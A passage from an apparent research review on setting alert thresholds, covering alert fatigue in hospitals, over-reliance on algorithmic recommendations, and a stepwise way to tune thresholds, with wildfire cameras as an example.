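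Using four years of hospital data, the researchers estimated that their policies would cut alerts by up to 50%, the risk to patients by more than 40%, and improper responses to life-threatening alerts by 37%. These modelled gains depend on how fatigue works, and Ancker and colleagues saw little sign that doctors gradually tired of a new reminder.

The best threshold may also differ between patients. Shechter and Hudson (2022) describe a model that learns which vital signs are safe for each patient during the hospital stay and accounts for how repeated false alarms make clinicians less responsive.

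Responders who follow alerts too readily create a different problem. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who treats a recommendation as the default and has a reason to avoid departing from it. A doctor, for example, might fear blame for ignoring a warning. The decision-maker then responds too strongly to recommendations, and the algorithm can improve decisions by withholding some of them.

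Alert fatigue and excessive compliance can therefore both justify sending fewer weak alerts. But if the threshold is very strict, responders may disregard alerts because they are so rare, as in one of Raji and Liu's models. A lower threshold is easiest to justify where responders would otherwise miss most of the additional events it detects and can check an alert with little effort, as with wildfire cameras in remote areas at night.

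An operator who doesn't know how responders will behave could start with a fairly strict threshold and measure how often responders act on alerts about events they had not recognised. The operator could then lower the threshold in steps, as long as each step adds enough detections to justify the extra false alarms.
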